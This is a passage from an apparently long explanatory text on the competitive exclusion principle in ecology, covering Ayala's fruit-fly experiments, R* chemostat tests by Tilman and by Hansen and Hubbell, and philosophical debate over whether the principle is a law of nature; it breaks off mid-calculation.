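For the CH strain the sum is 0.66. Ford (1972), in *Ecological Partitioning by Drosophila Populations*, explains that Ayala thought he had invalidated the principle because of this low yield. The flies coexisted, but the mixture showed no sign of the fuller use of resources that ecologists expected from species with different niches. Ayala had more evidence than Hardin's imaginary ecologist had, because the sum could have exceeded 1 even though both species survived.

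### An equilibrium that the equations do not allow

If neither population is growing or shrinking, the Lotka–Volterra equations give the competition coefficients directly. Let *D. pseudoobscura* (AR) be species 1 and *D. serrata* species 2:

$$\alpha_{12}=\frac{664-252}{278}\approx 1.48,\qquad \alpha_{21}=\frac{1251-278}{252}\approx 3.86.$$

For stable coexistence, the product of the two coefficients must be less than 1, but here it is about 5.7. With coefficients this large, a few *D. pseudoobscura* among 1,251 *D. serrata* should decline, and so should a few *D. serrata* among 664 *D. pseudoobscura*. The equations do have an equilibrium with both species present, but it is unstable, so any disturbance should send one species to extinction.

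The same calculation was circular when an ecologist used it to explain why two fish species coexist in a lake, but Ayala's use of it was not. He assumed the equations were right, which implied that the mixture he was observing could not last. If the mixture was stable, the equations do not describe these flies.

By 1973, Ayala and his colleagues had results for eight combinations of species and strains. Both species persisted in all eight, and in seven the product of the coefficients was greater than 1. The highest product was 33.4, for *D. nebulosa* and *D. serrata* at 19 °C.

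### The replies in *Nature*, 1970 to 1972

Gause published a criticism of Ayala's article in 1970, and Ayala published a defence. Gause had written in 1934 that both species survive indefinitely only when they occupy different niches, so the flies' coexistence contradicts this only if sharing a bottle and its food gives them the same niche. According to Ranganath and Krishnamurthy, Ayala wrote in 1970 that a niche includes all of a species' relations to temperature, light, humidity, food, living space and other organisms. By his own definition, the two flies had different niches, since one wins in warm bottles and the other in cool ones.

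That difference comes from a separate measurement, but it does not explain the coexistence. A species that tolerates cold better gains a refuge if the temperature varies, but Ayala kept his flies at a constant temperature. At 23.5 °C the two species may have been more evenly matched than at 19 or 25 °C, which would slow exclusion without preventing it.

Lachaise (1979), in *Le concept de niche chez les Drosophiles*, cites another of Ayala's claims from 1970, that species competing for one limited resource can coexist if each inhibits the other less than it inhibits itself. Many defenders of the principle would agree and add that two such species have different niches. To that extent, the two sides disagreed more about the meaning of "niche" than about how the flies behaved.

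Ford lists Richard Borowsky's 1971 reply among the papers that reinterpreted Ayala's results and reconciled them with the principle. Borowsky thus disputed the conclusion Ayala drew from the coexistence, not the coexistence itself.

In a 1972 paper on the criteria for validating or invalidating the principle, Janis Antonovics and Ford accepted the counts but disputed the inference that a low yield means the species have identical niches. They argued that a low yield shows only that the species interfere with each other. Adult flies may collide or disturb each other's egg-laying, and larvae foul the food with waste. This interference can lower the yield even if the two species use somewhat different resources.

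Ford's own experiments with two strains of *D. melanogaster* support this. He mixed them in different proportions and compared the number of offspring with what each strain produced alone. In one experiment, mixtures with unequal numbers of the two strains tended to yield less than expected. Yet in two of the five generations he tested, whichever strain was rarer did better than its share. An advantage for the rarer type keeps a mixture going, so a low yield does not rule out ordinary coexistence. Ford took the advantage as a sign of ecological differences but did not identify them.

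Antonovics and Ford's argument still leaves a difficulty, because interference between species in the Lotka–Volterra equations just makes the competition coefficients larger, which makes exclusion more likely. A stable mixture in those equations always has percentages that add up to more than 100. Interference can therefore explain Ayala's numbers only if the equations are wrong.

Michael Gilpin and Kenneth Justice argued in 1972 that the Lotka–Volterra equations were the problem. They used data that Ayala had published the year before, in which each of two fly species became fitter relative to the other as its share of a fixed total fell. On a graph of one species' numbers against the other's, the equations put every mixture in which the first species neither grows nor shrinks on a straight line. Gilpin and Justice fitted a curve instead, and a curve can pass through a stable mixture that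 no straight line allows. They did not dispute Ayala's counts or that the two species had the same niche.

### Equations that fit the flies

Gilpin then joined Ayala and Joan Ehrenfeld to look for better equations. They worked with *D. pseudoobscura* and a third species, *D. willistoni*, at 21.5 °C. In one set of experiments they followed populations for a year, or about 15 generations. In another they mixed the two species in many proportions and recorded how the numbers changed in a week. For example, 60 *D. pseudoobscura* among 1,200 *D. willistoni* became 86 among 1,240.

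Ayala and colleagues fitted eleven sets of equations to the one-week changes and preferred one that adds a single number, $\theta$ (theta), to the Lotka–Volterra equations. For species 1, slightly rearranged, it is

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt}=r_1N_1\left[1-\left(\frac{N_1}{K_1}\right)^{\theta_1}-\frac{\alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right].$$

If $\theta_1$ is 1, this is the old equation. If it is less than 1, the first individuals added to a population slow its growth more than later ones do. With $\theta_1=0.5$, a population at a quarter of its carrying capacity has half its maximum growth rate per individual, instead of three-quarters as in the old equation.

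The year-long populations provided a check, because the researchers had not used them to fit the equations:

| | *D. willistoni* | *D. pseudoobscura* |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the mixture | 657 | 399 |
| Predicted by Lotka–Volterra | 237 | 687 |
| Predicted with $\theta$ | 616 | 441 |

The new equation did much better, though the comparison overstates its advantage a little. The researchers chose it after trying many others on the same flies, and they left out three mixtures that a colleague had measured a year earlier and that did not fit the general pattern.

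A made-up example shows how $\theta$ removes the puzzle in Ayala's counts. Give two species carrying capacities of 100, competition coefficients of 0.7 and a $\theta$ of 0.5. A few individuals of either species among 100 of the other grow at 30 percent of their maximum rate, so both persist, and they settle at about 46 each. The total of 92 is lower than either species reaches alone. An ecologist who assumed the Lotka–Volterra equations would calculate both coefficients as

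$$\frac{100-46}{46}\approx 1.17,$$

multiply them to get about 1.38, and conclude that this perfectly stable mixture was impossible.

Changing the equations does not refute the principle. If the two species were complete competitors, the growth of both would depend on their combined number, and the one that could still grow at the higher total would win. Changing the shape of the growth curves would alter how fast the other species disappeared, but it would still disappear. In the equation with $\theta$, however, a fly is affected differently by members of its own species than by members of the other, so the two species are not complete competitors.

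A good fit cannot show how the flies differ. Gilpin and Ayala (1976), in *Schoener's model and Drosophila competition*, fitted the same one-week changes with an energy-based equation by Thomas Schoener. It fitted better than Lotka–Volterra but not as well as the equation with $\theta$. In Schoener's equation, each species has an energy supply that it divides only among its own members, and it loses energy through contact with the other species. An ecologist who accepted this equation would conclude that the flies had separate energy supplies and interfered with each other, but the equation with $\theta$ requires neither.

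### Had Ayala simply not waited long enough?

Ranganath and Krishnamurthy defended the principle in another way. They had kept two other fly species together, *D. nasuta* and *D. neonasuta*, and *D. neonasuta* had always died out, after 7 to 27 weeks depending on the strains. They reworded the principle to say that forms with "absolutely identical functional status" cannot coexist indefinitely, where functional status means roughly how a species deals with its surroundings at a given time. If one species is even slightly less efficient, it will disappear "given enough time", and perhaps Ayala's flies needed more time.

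They did not measure the functional status of Ayala's flies, and they held that nobody can predict how long exclusion will take without running the experiment. As a result, no period of coexistence could count as evidence against their position.

Experiments can still detect slow exclusion, because a species with a small, fixed advantage should slowly increase its share from any starting point. Ayala and his colleagues started three of their year-long mixtures with *D. pseudoobscura* at 20, 50 and 80 percent of 1,000 flies. Its share rose in the first and fell in the third, and from about day 90 it fluctuated around 38 percent in all three. Slow exclusion is therefore not a credible explanation for this pair's apparent coexistence.

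Even a mixture like that may not last. In *Extinction due to evolution of a competitor*, Mitchell and Arthur (1991) kept *D. simulans* and *D. funebris* together for many generations. The two species seemed to coexist stably for a long time, but then *D. funebris* quickly died out, apparently because *D. simulans* had evolved into a stronger competitor. If so, the extinction does not show that the two original populations were unable to coexist.

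### What a refutation would have needed

Ayala had good evidence that his flies competed, and his critics did not dispute that they coexisted, but he lacked good evidence that they were complete competitors. His only argument for that was the low yield, and Antonovics and Ford were right that interference could produce one. Their own case for a difference in niches was no stronger, because it rested on the advantage of being rare, and they identified no resource that the flies divided. The one-week counts are the best independent evidence in the dispute, and they show that flies of the two species were not interchangeable but do not explain why.

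For his refutation to hold, Ayala would have had to define beforehand what counted as the same niche, then measure the niche of each species kept alone. This is manageable in a milk bottle. He could have recorded where each species laid its eggs, how deep its larvae fed and how it coped with the other species' waste. He would also have had to find out how many factors limited the flies, because two limiting factors can support two species. He described the flies as competing for food and space, which may be two such factors.

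Niches are harder to count in fruit flies because the insects live very differently before and after metamorphosis. Lachaise asks whether larvae and adults have separate niches, though he prefers to give each species a single one, partly because one stage of a species could otherwise, in theory, exclude another. But the number of niches matters less here than what limits each stage. If *D. serrata* did better as larvae in crowded food and *D. pseudoobscura* did better as crowded adults, the two species could coexist however many niches an ecologist assigned them. Ayala could have tested this by giving the adults more room without changing the larvae's food, and then giving the larvae more food without changing the adults' room.

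If all these measurements had matched and mixtures had still returned to the same proportions from different starting points, the result would have been strong evidence against Gause's 1934 statement. A defender could then have kept the principle only by making it true by definition, counting whatever lets each species recover when it is rare as a niche difference.

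## Can the losing species be named before the contest?

Ayala and his critics argued about what two fruit fly species had in common only after both had survived. Other ecologists in the 1970s measured each species growing alone, calculated from the measurements which one should lose, and only then mixed the two. A prediction made this way can fail because it doesn't depend on how the mixture turns out.

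Gause came close to naming the loser in advance in 1934, when he took his competition coefficients from cultures of single species. But Pâslaru (2022) points out in *Laws of Ecology and Their Promise of Explanations* that Gause made no specific predictions about which species would win. Hsu (1993) objects in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems* that competition coefficients are not physical quantities and that nobody can measure them before the experiment. That is a little too strong, since MacArthur and Levins calculated a coefficient from what two species eat. Still, ecologists usually have to put the species together to find out how much each reduces the other's growth. Hsu prefers equations for how each species consumes a resource, because an experimenter can measure all the constants in them beforehand.

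### How to calculate R*

The most useful of these measurements is R*, the resource level that a population needs just to maintain itself. To calculate it, ecologists often use a growth curve that the French biologist Jacques Monod proposed for bacteria in 1942:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{\mu R}{K+R}-m.$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate per individual of a population of size $N$. $R$ is the amount of the resource in the surroundings, and $\mu$ (mu) is the rate at which the population would multiply if the resource were unlimited. The half-saturation constant $K$ is the resource level at which the population multiplies at half that rate. It is not the carrying capacity, which is also written $K$ in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The loss rate $m$ is the rate at which individuals die or wash away.

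A population holds steady when its growth equals its losses:

$$\frac{\mu R}{K+R}=m.$$

Multiply both sides by $K+R$ to get $\mu R=mK+mR$, collect the terms with $R$, and divide:

$$R^*=\frac{Km}{\mu-m}.$$

The formula makes sense only if $\mu$ is greater than $m$. Otherwise the population dies out however much food it has.

In a chemostat, the experimenter sets the loss rate. If a quarter of a litre flows through a one-litre vessel every day, it removes organisms of every species at a per-capita rate of 0.25 per day.

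Suppose species A has a $\mu$ of 1.0 a day and a $K$ of 2, and species B has a $\mu$ of 1.5 and a $K$ of 6. With a loss rate of 0.25, their R* values are

$$R^*_A=\frac{2\times 0.25}{1.0-0.25}\approx 0.67,\qquad R^*_B=\frac{6\times 0.25}{1.5-0.25}=1.2.$$

A should win, although B pulls ahead while food is plentiful. At a resource level of 20, B grows at 0.90 a day and A at 0.66. But the growing populations use up the food, and below a level of 6, A grows faster. Once A has brought the food down to 0.67, B shrinks by about 10 percent a day.

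Which of the two species "multiplies faster", in Hardin's phrase, therefore depends on the food level. An ecologist who compared them in a rich medium would name the wrong loser. Temperature can also affect R* and the growth rate differently. In one study, R* fell and then rose as the water warmed in all four species of algae tested, while the growth rate followed a different pattern.

The winner can also depend on the loss rate, as *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model* (2018) notes for two bacteria in a chemostat. If the inflow contains enough food, the same two species give these predictions:

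| Loss rate per day | R* of A | R* of B | Predicted survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.2 | A |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | no prediction |
| 0.90 | 18 | 9 | B |

An experimenter should therefore be able to turn the loser into the winner by speeding up the pump. This is a demanding test, because a vague belief that A is "better adapted" gives no reason to expect the reversal.

If a niche includes how a species responds to its food, A and B do not occupy the "precisely the same niche" that Hardin required. In tests based on R*, two species share a niche if the same single factor limits both. An experimenter can check this in advance, and the resulting claim covers many more pairs of species than Hardin's.

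### Two algae and two nutrients

The American ecologist David Tilman published the best-known test in 1977. He used two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Diatoms are algae that build shells of silica, so they need silicate as well as phosphate. Tilman measured how each species grew alone when one of these nutrients was scarce. He then made predictions with two models, Monod's and one in which growth depends on the nutrients already stored in cells, so that he was not relying entirely on one growth curve.

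*Asterionella* could live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. Tilman predicted that *Asterionella* would dominate where phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* where silicate limited both. In between, where silicate limited *Asterionella* and phosphate limited *Cyclotella*, the two would coexist.

Pâslaru describes one phosphate-limited culture that began with about 1,000 cells of each species per millilitre. After 24 days, Tilman counted more than 10,000 cells of *Asterionella* and found no *Cyclotella* in the one millilitre he examined. Some *Cyclotella* may have remained, because even with three cells left per millilitre, a sample of that size would contain none about 5 percent of the time. Tilman also treated a species as dominant once it made up 95 percent of the cells, which is a looser standard than extinction.

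Tilman's prediction of coexistence is the best answer to the charge of circularity. Unlike Hardin's imaginary ecologist, Tilman knew beforehand how the species differed and calculated where the difference would matter. If the algae had coexisted in the phosphate-limited culture, he could not have explained it by their different silicate needs, because silicate was not limiting there.

Tilman's model also accounted for over 70 percent of the variance in the two species along a natural gradient of phosphate and silica in Lake Michigan. This figure measures how closely the model matched the pattern in the lake, not the share of his predictions that came true. The lake data are weaker evidence than the cultures because other conditions may also change along the gradient.

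In another series of experiments, temperature determined the winner. From measurements of how *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, grew on silicate, researchers predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20 °C and that *Synedra* would displace *Asterionella* above it. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports these outcomes in experiments between 8 and 24 °C. At 20 °C, the researchers found no significant difference between the species' growth on silicate, yet *Synedra* won every time.

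The axiom of inequality could explain that last result, since a difference too small to measure could still decide the contest, but anyone who explains it this way is inferring the difference from the result. More precise measurements of each species alone could show whether *Synedra* had the lower R* at that temperature.

### Three contests between bacteria

In 1980, S. R. Hansen and Stephen Hubbell, who later proposed neutral theory, ran a similar test with bacteria in a chemostat. The only scarce nutrient was tryptophan, an amino acid. They grew each strain alone, measured its $\mu$ and $K$, and calculated its R*. Three pairs of competitors gave these results, with concentrations in micrograms per litre:

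| Pair | Strain | $\mu$ per hour | $K$ | R* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Escherichia coli* | 0.81 | 3.0 | 0.24 | won |
| 1 | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.91 | 310 | 21.9 | lost |
| 2 | *E. coli*, resistant to nalidixic acid | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | lost |
| 2 | *E. coli*, resistant to spectinomycin | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.14 | won |
| 3 | *E. coli*, resistant to nalidixic acid | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | persisted |
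| 3 | *E. coli*, resistant to spectinomycin | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.20 | persisted |

In the first pair, the species with the higher maximum growth rate lost, as A's rival did in the made-up example. Hsu adds that the predicted winners of the first two contests started in much smaller numbers than the predicted losers. So a head start cannot explain why they won.

The third contest used the same two strains as the second. Hansen and Hubbell added just enough nalidixic acid, an antibiotic, to slow the susceptible strain and make the two R* values nearly equal. Both strains lasted the full 120 hours. Their maximum growth rates were now 0.68 and 0.41 per hour, so a prediction that the faster-growing strain would exclude the other would have been wrong.

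Still, 120 hours is too short to rule out a slow exclusion. If one strain's R* had been 10 percent higher than the other's, its population would have fallen by only about half in that time. In the second contest, the losing strain would have fallen by about 93 percent in the 120 hours after its rival had brought the tryptophan down. So Hansen and Hubbell could tell a near tie from a clear advantage. A true tie would contradict Hardin's strong form but not the mathematics, since proofs such as the one in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) assume that every species has a different R*.

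The antibiotic may also have been a second limiting factor. Hsu describes a later model by Lenski and Hattingh in which only the resistant strain removes the antibiotic from the water. This helps the susceptible strain, so the two can coexist even without a tie. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could start cultures with different proportions of the two strains. If the strains were tied, each culture would roughly keep its starting proportions, apart from chance changes, but if removal of the antibiotic allowed them to coexist, the cultures would tend towards the same mixture.

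Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019), in *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, reported a case where this test mattered. Two species of plankton had nearly identical phosphorus requirements when grown alone, so a tie seemed possible. But when phosphorus was scarce, they moved towards a stable mixture from different starting proportions. The two species absorbed different parts of the light spectrum, which Burson and colleagues considered the likely reason. Measuring only phosphorus would not have revealed this difference.

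### Thirteen papers, counted twice

Such experiments are rarer than the fame of Tilman's theory suggests. Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* that they had found relatively few well-designed tests among 1,333 papers citing his publications of 1980 and 1982. In their original 2005 review, they counted eight experimental papers that supported the R* concept and five that did not.

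Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), who knew some of those five papers, disagreed. In *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, they reviewed the same 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported R\*. They wrote that the conditions in the remaining one were not suitable for a proper test, and that research on microbes and aquatic life contained many more experiments consistent with the theory.

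The difference between the two counts is large. If each paper had tested a single pair of species and a coin toss had named the winner, at least 8 of the 13 predictions would still come true about 29 percent of the time, but at least 12 would do so less than 0.2 percent of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real papers often report several contests, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on who does the counting.

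Circularity could also return here. Reviewers may look harder for faults in experiments that they know contradicted the theory than in ones that supported it. They could avoid this by using only the methods to decide which experiments were proper tests, before reading the results.

In their reply, Miller and colleagues agreed that most well-conducted experiments supported the theory, but maintained that researchers had not tested many of its other predictions enough to generalise, especially those about how quickly resources arrive and species consume them. Most tests took place in laboratories or small experimental systems, with algae or other freshwater organisms that make their own food. This record supports the theory much better for plankton in a flask than for trees or birds. It is hard to ensure that only one resource limits a bird population, and harder still to follow that population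 for dozens of generations.

Even for microbes, the evidence was uneven. *Pure competition of multiple species during mixed-substrate microbial growth* showed that, in its model, measurements of single species completely determine how a mixture behaves. The model predicts the flow rates and nutrient supplies at which species should coexist, the number of cells of each, and how the mixture should respond if the supply changes. For nutrients that can replace each other, only the response to a changed supply had been tested. The ecologist Rothhaupt tested it with two species of rotifer, tiny animals that he fed on two species of algae. Nobody had tested any of the three predictions in microbes.

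Later results have also been mixed. One group measured how temperature affected growth and nutrient uptake in six species of freshwater algae, then paired the species in every combination at different temperatures and nutrient levels. Their model did clearly better than guessing, but it predicted the winner correctly in only 72 percent of the contests.

### When the forecast fails

Chemostat theory predicts that the loss rate at which one species takes over from another does not depend on how much nutrient flows in. The formula for R* contains no term for the inflow, so A and B should change places at a loss rate of 0.75 in both rich and poor media. Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*, using a cyanobacterium, *Microcystis novacekii*, and a green alga, *Scenedesmus quadricauda*. They found that the loss rate at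 which dominance switched changed with the ammonium concentration. One possible reason is that more ammonium supports a denser culture in which the cells shade each other, so that light also becomes limiting. Measuring the light inside the vessel would show whether this is possible.

Researchers can also get the outcome they expect for an unexpected reason. In experiments with five species of bacteria, the competitive ranking reversed as the researchers diluted the cultures more heavily, and the slowest grower went from the best competitor to the worst. This looks just like the reversal between A and B, and the researchers suspected that slow growers did relatively better when nutrients were scarce. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff* reports that they tested this idea and found it was wrong. An ecologist who checked only which species won would have counted the reversal as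 a success for R*.

To check whether the winner poisoned its rival, an experimenter can measure how much of the resource is left. In the theorem that Hsu presents, the winning species brings the nutrient down to exactly its R*. Hansen and Hubbell's *E. coli* should therefore have left about 0.24 micrograms of tryptophan per litre. A species that won by poisoning its rival would be unlikely to leave the predicted amount.

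Coexistence on a single resource is a more direct challenge to the principle. In one chemostat, yeast and *E. coli* competed for glucose, which limited their growth, but reached a stable mixture. *Coexistence of S. cerevisiae and E. coli in chemostat under substrate competition* reports that the cultures also produced acetate and ethanol. Acetic acid strongly inhibited *E. coli* grown alone under acidic conditions but did not significantly inhibit yeast. Acetic acid is therefore a plausible second limiting factor, and the evidence for its effect is independent of the observed coexistence.

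Two types of *E. coli* can coexist even when glucose is the only carbon source. *Tests of ecological mechanisms promoting the stable coexistence of two bacterial genotypes* reports that each type had an advantage when it was in the minority. The researchers recognised that this did not fit a simple model of exclusion. One explanation they considered was that one type did better when glucose was abundant and the other when it was scarce.

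*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023) examined a similar pair of strains, L and S, from a long-running evolution experiment. The two reached a stable mixture when the researchers diluted the culture a hundredfold each day and gave it fresh glucose. L excretes more acetate than S, and S depends on this extra acetate. In a simulation, L disappeared when S had plenty of acetate from another source. The researchers then split the mixed cultures and added about 36 molecules of acetate per molecule of glucose to some of them, and L died out, as they had predicted.

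This is much better evidence than a difference found after the fact, because the researchers identified what allowed the strains to coexist and predicted which one would disappear if they changed it. If L had survived the added acetate, that would have counted against their explanation.

### Which belief does a failure count against?

Suppose an ecologist predicts that A will drive out B, and the prediction fails. At least one of four things is wrong:

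- **The measurements.** She may have misjudged $\mu$ or $K$, or the organisms may have evolved since she measured them. She can take survivors out of the mixture, grow each species alone again and recalculate R*.
- **The growth curve.** Monod's curve may not describe these species, perhaps because they store nutrients. She can measure their growth at more resource levels, and in food supplies that fluctuate as they do in the mixture.
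- **The single limiting factor.** Something besides the food may be holding back one of the species or helping it. She can change the amount of whatever she suspects and see whether the species grows differently.
- **The principle.** Two species that share one limiting factor, and need different amounts of it, may sometimes both persist.

If B eliminates A, the principle still holds, because one species has eliminated the other. The ecologist predicted the wrong loser, so the fault must lie with the measurements, the growth curve or the assumption that only food mattered. The same is true of Miyazaki and colleagues' shifting switch point and the unexplained reversal among the five bacteria. A test that names the loser depends on more than the principle, so many failures of such tests don't count against the principle.

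Lasting coexistence could count against it. Here the leftover resource can help her find the fault. Suppose A and B both hold steady at a loss rate of 0.25, and the food stays at 1.2. That is exactly what B needs, but A should be growing by

$$\frac{1.0\times 1.2}{2+1.2}-0.25=0.125$$

a day. If her measurements and growth curve are right, something else must be costing A 12.5 percent of its population every day. If the food stays at 0.67 instead, A is where it should be, and B must be getting an extra 0.10 a day from somewhere, as S did from acetate. She therefore knows which species to examine and how large the missing effect has to be.

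If she finds an effect of that size and removing it ends coexistence, the principle has passed a fair test. If new measurements confirm both R* values, the growth curves hold in water from the mixture, and no other factor she changes makes a difference, she should start to doubt that sharing a limiting factor is enough to eliminate one of these species.

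## Is the principle a law of nature?

Justus calls the competitive exclusion principle perhaps the best candidate for a distinctively ecological law, but many ecologists doubt that their subject needs such laws. Nautilus' *The Hidden Power Laws of Ecosystems* (2015) reports that at a 2013 meeting of the Ecological Society of America, the ecologist Tony Ives called for a vote on whether to look for general laws, and two-thirds of the room voted no.

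Philosophers usually hold that a law of nature must be more than a truth of logic or mathematics. If the competitive exclusion principle is a law in that sense, it is not a tautology. But it could also be neither a law nor a tautology, if it is an ordinary empirical claim with too many exceptions to be a law.

### Uranium spheres and gold spheres

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, philosophers traditionally expected a law to be true, to hold universally and to support counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, uses a standard pair of examples. Suppose that every solid sphere of enriched uranium is less than 100 metres across, and so is every solid sphere of gold. A chain reaction would start long before anyone could finish a uranium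 sphere that large, but nothing we know about gold rules out a gold one. Only the uranium generalisation supports a claim about what would happen if somebody tried to build a larger sphere, so only it has the force of a law.

The competitive exclusion principle is meant to be like the statement about uranium. Hutchinson's two freshwater crustaceans lived together only on the Isle of Man, which could be an accident of which species reached which stream. But an ecologist who appeals to the principle claims that if someone had carried the faster-breeding species into an Irish stream where the two had the same niche, one of them would have disappeared.

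Beatty also requires a law to be true as a matter of empirical fact, so no tautology can be a law on that definition, however general it is.

### What evolution makes, it can undo

Beatty argues that biology has no laws of its own. In his view, every general truth about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes something evolution happened to produce. His main example is Mendel's first law, which states that half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. But genes influence how eggs and sperm form, so natural selection can change the ratio, and some genes do get into more than half.

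Evolution can also reach different results from the same starting point. According to Bergmann's rule, warm-blooded animals of the same species tend to be larger in colder climates, because a large body loses heat more slowly for its size. Thicker fur and burrowing also save heat, and populations that evolved one of these instead of larger bodies are exceptions to the rule.

The competitive exclusion principle seems to escape this argument because it is conditional. If one of two complete competitors evolves to eat different food, the principle no longer applies to them, so it is not shown to be false. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky had defended Mendel's law in the same way, by treating organisms with biased ratios as outside its conditions. Beatty replied that we must not put so much into the "if" part of a law that the "then" part follows by mathematics.

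This warning creates a difficulty for the principle. "Two species that eat the same seeds cannot coexist" is an empirical claim, but it has exceptions. "Two species that satisfy every assumption of Volterra's proof, and have different values of $\varepsilon/\gamma$, cannot coexist" has no exceptions, but it is a theorem. A law in Beatty's sense would need enough conditions to make it true, but not so many that it could be proved from them.

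Beatty's further argument is less convincing. Ecologists dispute how often competition, predation or chance colonisation shapes a community, and Beatty takes such disputes as a sign that biologists do not expect universal laws. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, answers with an example from Martin Carrier. Near the Earth's surface, a body falls with constant acceleration if gravity is the only force on it. Parachutists fall differently, but this doesn't refute the law, because air resistance also acts on them. Physicists, like ecologists, have to find out which factors matter in a given case. Similarly, the principle could be a law even if complete competition were rare in nature.

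### Can a theorem be a law?

Sober thinks a statement can be a law even if it can be proved mathematically. His example is a theorem that the British statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In populations of a certain kind, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the spread in fitness that offspring inherit. Take two strains of bacteria that are equally common and grow at 1.0 and 0.8 per day. The average growth rate is 0.9 and the variance is 0.01, so the average starts to rise by 0.01 per day each day. We can work this out without observing any bacteria. Sober still holds that the theorem governs populations as Newton's laws govern particles. It refers to no particular place or species, it covers populations that never existed, and it explains why real ones change as they do.

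Sober defines a **process law** as one that describes how systems of a certain kind develop over time, so that "bachelors are unmarried" does not count as a law too. Volterra's theorem meets this definition because it describes how a mixture of two species changes from any starting point. But some of the other versions of the principle listed in *Competitive Exclusion* are false if populations cycle, so only a version that states all its assumptions could be a law in Sober's sense.

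Sober's view allows the principle to be both provable and a law. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the principle as mere mathematics. It does not help if an ecologist defines two species as having the same niche only when one eliminates the other, because the principle would then be true by definition, like the statement about bachelors. Sober and Beatty agree that there are no empirical laws of evolution, so much of their disagreement is about how to use the word "law".

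### Weber's case for an empirical law

Weber (1999), in *The Aim and Structure of Ecological Theory*, argues that the principle is an empirical law of biology that evolution cannot undo, a kind of law Beatty thought impossible. Weber's version, which Eliot quotes, is that "species with insufficiently differentiated fundamental niches cannot coexist at equilibrium".

This wording avoids some of the trouble with Hardin's. It covers species whose niches are merely similar, so it can apply to real species even if no two are identical. Ecologists can also study fundamental niches by keeping each species alone. The words "at equilibrium" leave out populations that coexist through boom-and-bust cycles. But "insufficiently" must be given a number, because if two niches count as sufficiently different whenever both species survive, Weber's version is true by definition.

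Weber uses a distinction from the philosopher Kenneth Waters to explain why evolution cannot undo the principle. Evolutionary history determines which animals have blood vessels that contain the protein elastin. But any vessel with enough elastin will expand when the pressure inside it rises. Waters calls this second kind of generalization a **causal regularity**. Evolution could get rid of all such vessels without changing what they would do if they existed. Weber treats the principle in the same way, arguing that evolution determines which species have similar niches but not what happens when they do.

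Another reply to Beatty, *Laws of biological design*, uses the protein shells of spherical viruses. According to a theory by Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug, each shell consists of $60T$ protein units, where

$$T=h^2+hk+k^2$$

and $h$ and $k$ are whole numbers. This allows shells of 60, 180 or 240 units but not 120. Evolution need never have produced spherical viruses, but if it does, the formula restricts how it can build them. Beatty could answer that the formula is really geometry, just as he could answer Weber that the principle is really algebra. Weber's reply would have to be that mathematics alone doesn't tell us whether living species with similar niches behave as the algebra predicts.

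Weber's best answer to the charge of tautology concerns the principle's exceptions. Hutchinson had called the principle true except where there are good reasons not to expect it to be. Weber takes this to mean that ecologists can specify beforehand the conditions under which it fails. For example, a predator may keep both competitors too scarce to run short of food, or repeated disturbances may reduce the populations before exclusion is complete. An ecologist can look for predators and disturbances without knowing whether both species survived. If she finds none and both species persist at equilibrium, the result counts against the principle.

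But both examples are stated too loosely. Like the confiscations in Hardin's bank, a disturbance or predator that removes the same fraction of each species does not necessarily stop exclusion. To protect the weaker competitor, the disturbance or predator would have to harm the stronger competitor more, or change which of the two grows faster.

Weber admits that nobody has a complete list of exceptions, but he thinks theory supplies an "abstract scheme" that covers them all. In his view, only someone who believes every explanation must be a logical deduction would need more.

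### Two ways for a law to explain

According to Weber, the principle explains in two ways, the simpler of which is direct application. *Paramecium aurelia* repeatedly eliminated *P. caudatum* in Gause's tubes, and the principle explains this regularity by implying that no mixture of the two could be stable under those conditions.

The principle also describes a default state, meaning what would happen if nothing interfered. This helps to explain cases in which exclusion does not occur. An ecologist who finds many similar algae in a lake, instead of only the best competitor, looks for a cause, such as conditions that keep changing. Physicists use Newton's first law in the same way to explain a planet's curved path.

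Pâslaru objects that the principle contributes little in either role compared with the mechanisms involved. His example is Amur honeysuckle, a shrub from north-eastern China that displaces native plants in the United States. Ecologists explain its success by saying that it comes into leaf early and keeps its leaves late, releases chemicals from its roots and shoots that affect other plants, and has escaped its natural enemies. Saying that the shrub and the native plants had similar niches and therefore could not coexist would not explain how the shrub displaces them.

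The honeysuckle also raises a problem for the default state. Researchers ask why the shrub displaces its neighbours in America when it coexists with its neighbours in China, so they treat coexistence as the default. Weber could reply that the coexistence in China needs explaining as well. But if ecologists choose exclusion as the default for algae and coexistence for shrubs, the default may reflect only what they found surprising. Newton's first law makes straight-line motion the default for every body, so physicists have no such choice.

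As an alternative to direct application, Pâslaru borrows an account of explanation from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober. On this account, a simplified law explains an observation if it predicts something close to it from measured starting conditions. Pâslaru illustrates this with pheasants on Protection Island, off the coast of Washington State. There were 8 birds in 1937 and 30 in 1938, a 3.75-fold increase. If the population kept growing at that rate, by 1940 there should have been

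$$8\times 3.75^3\approx 422$$

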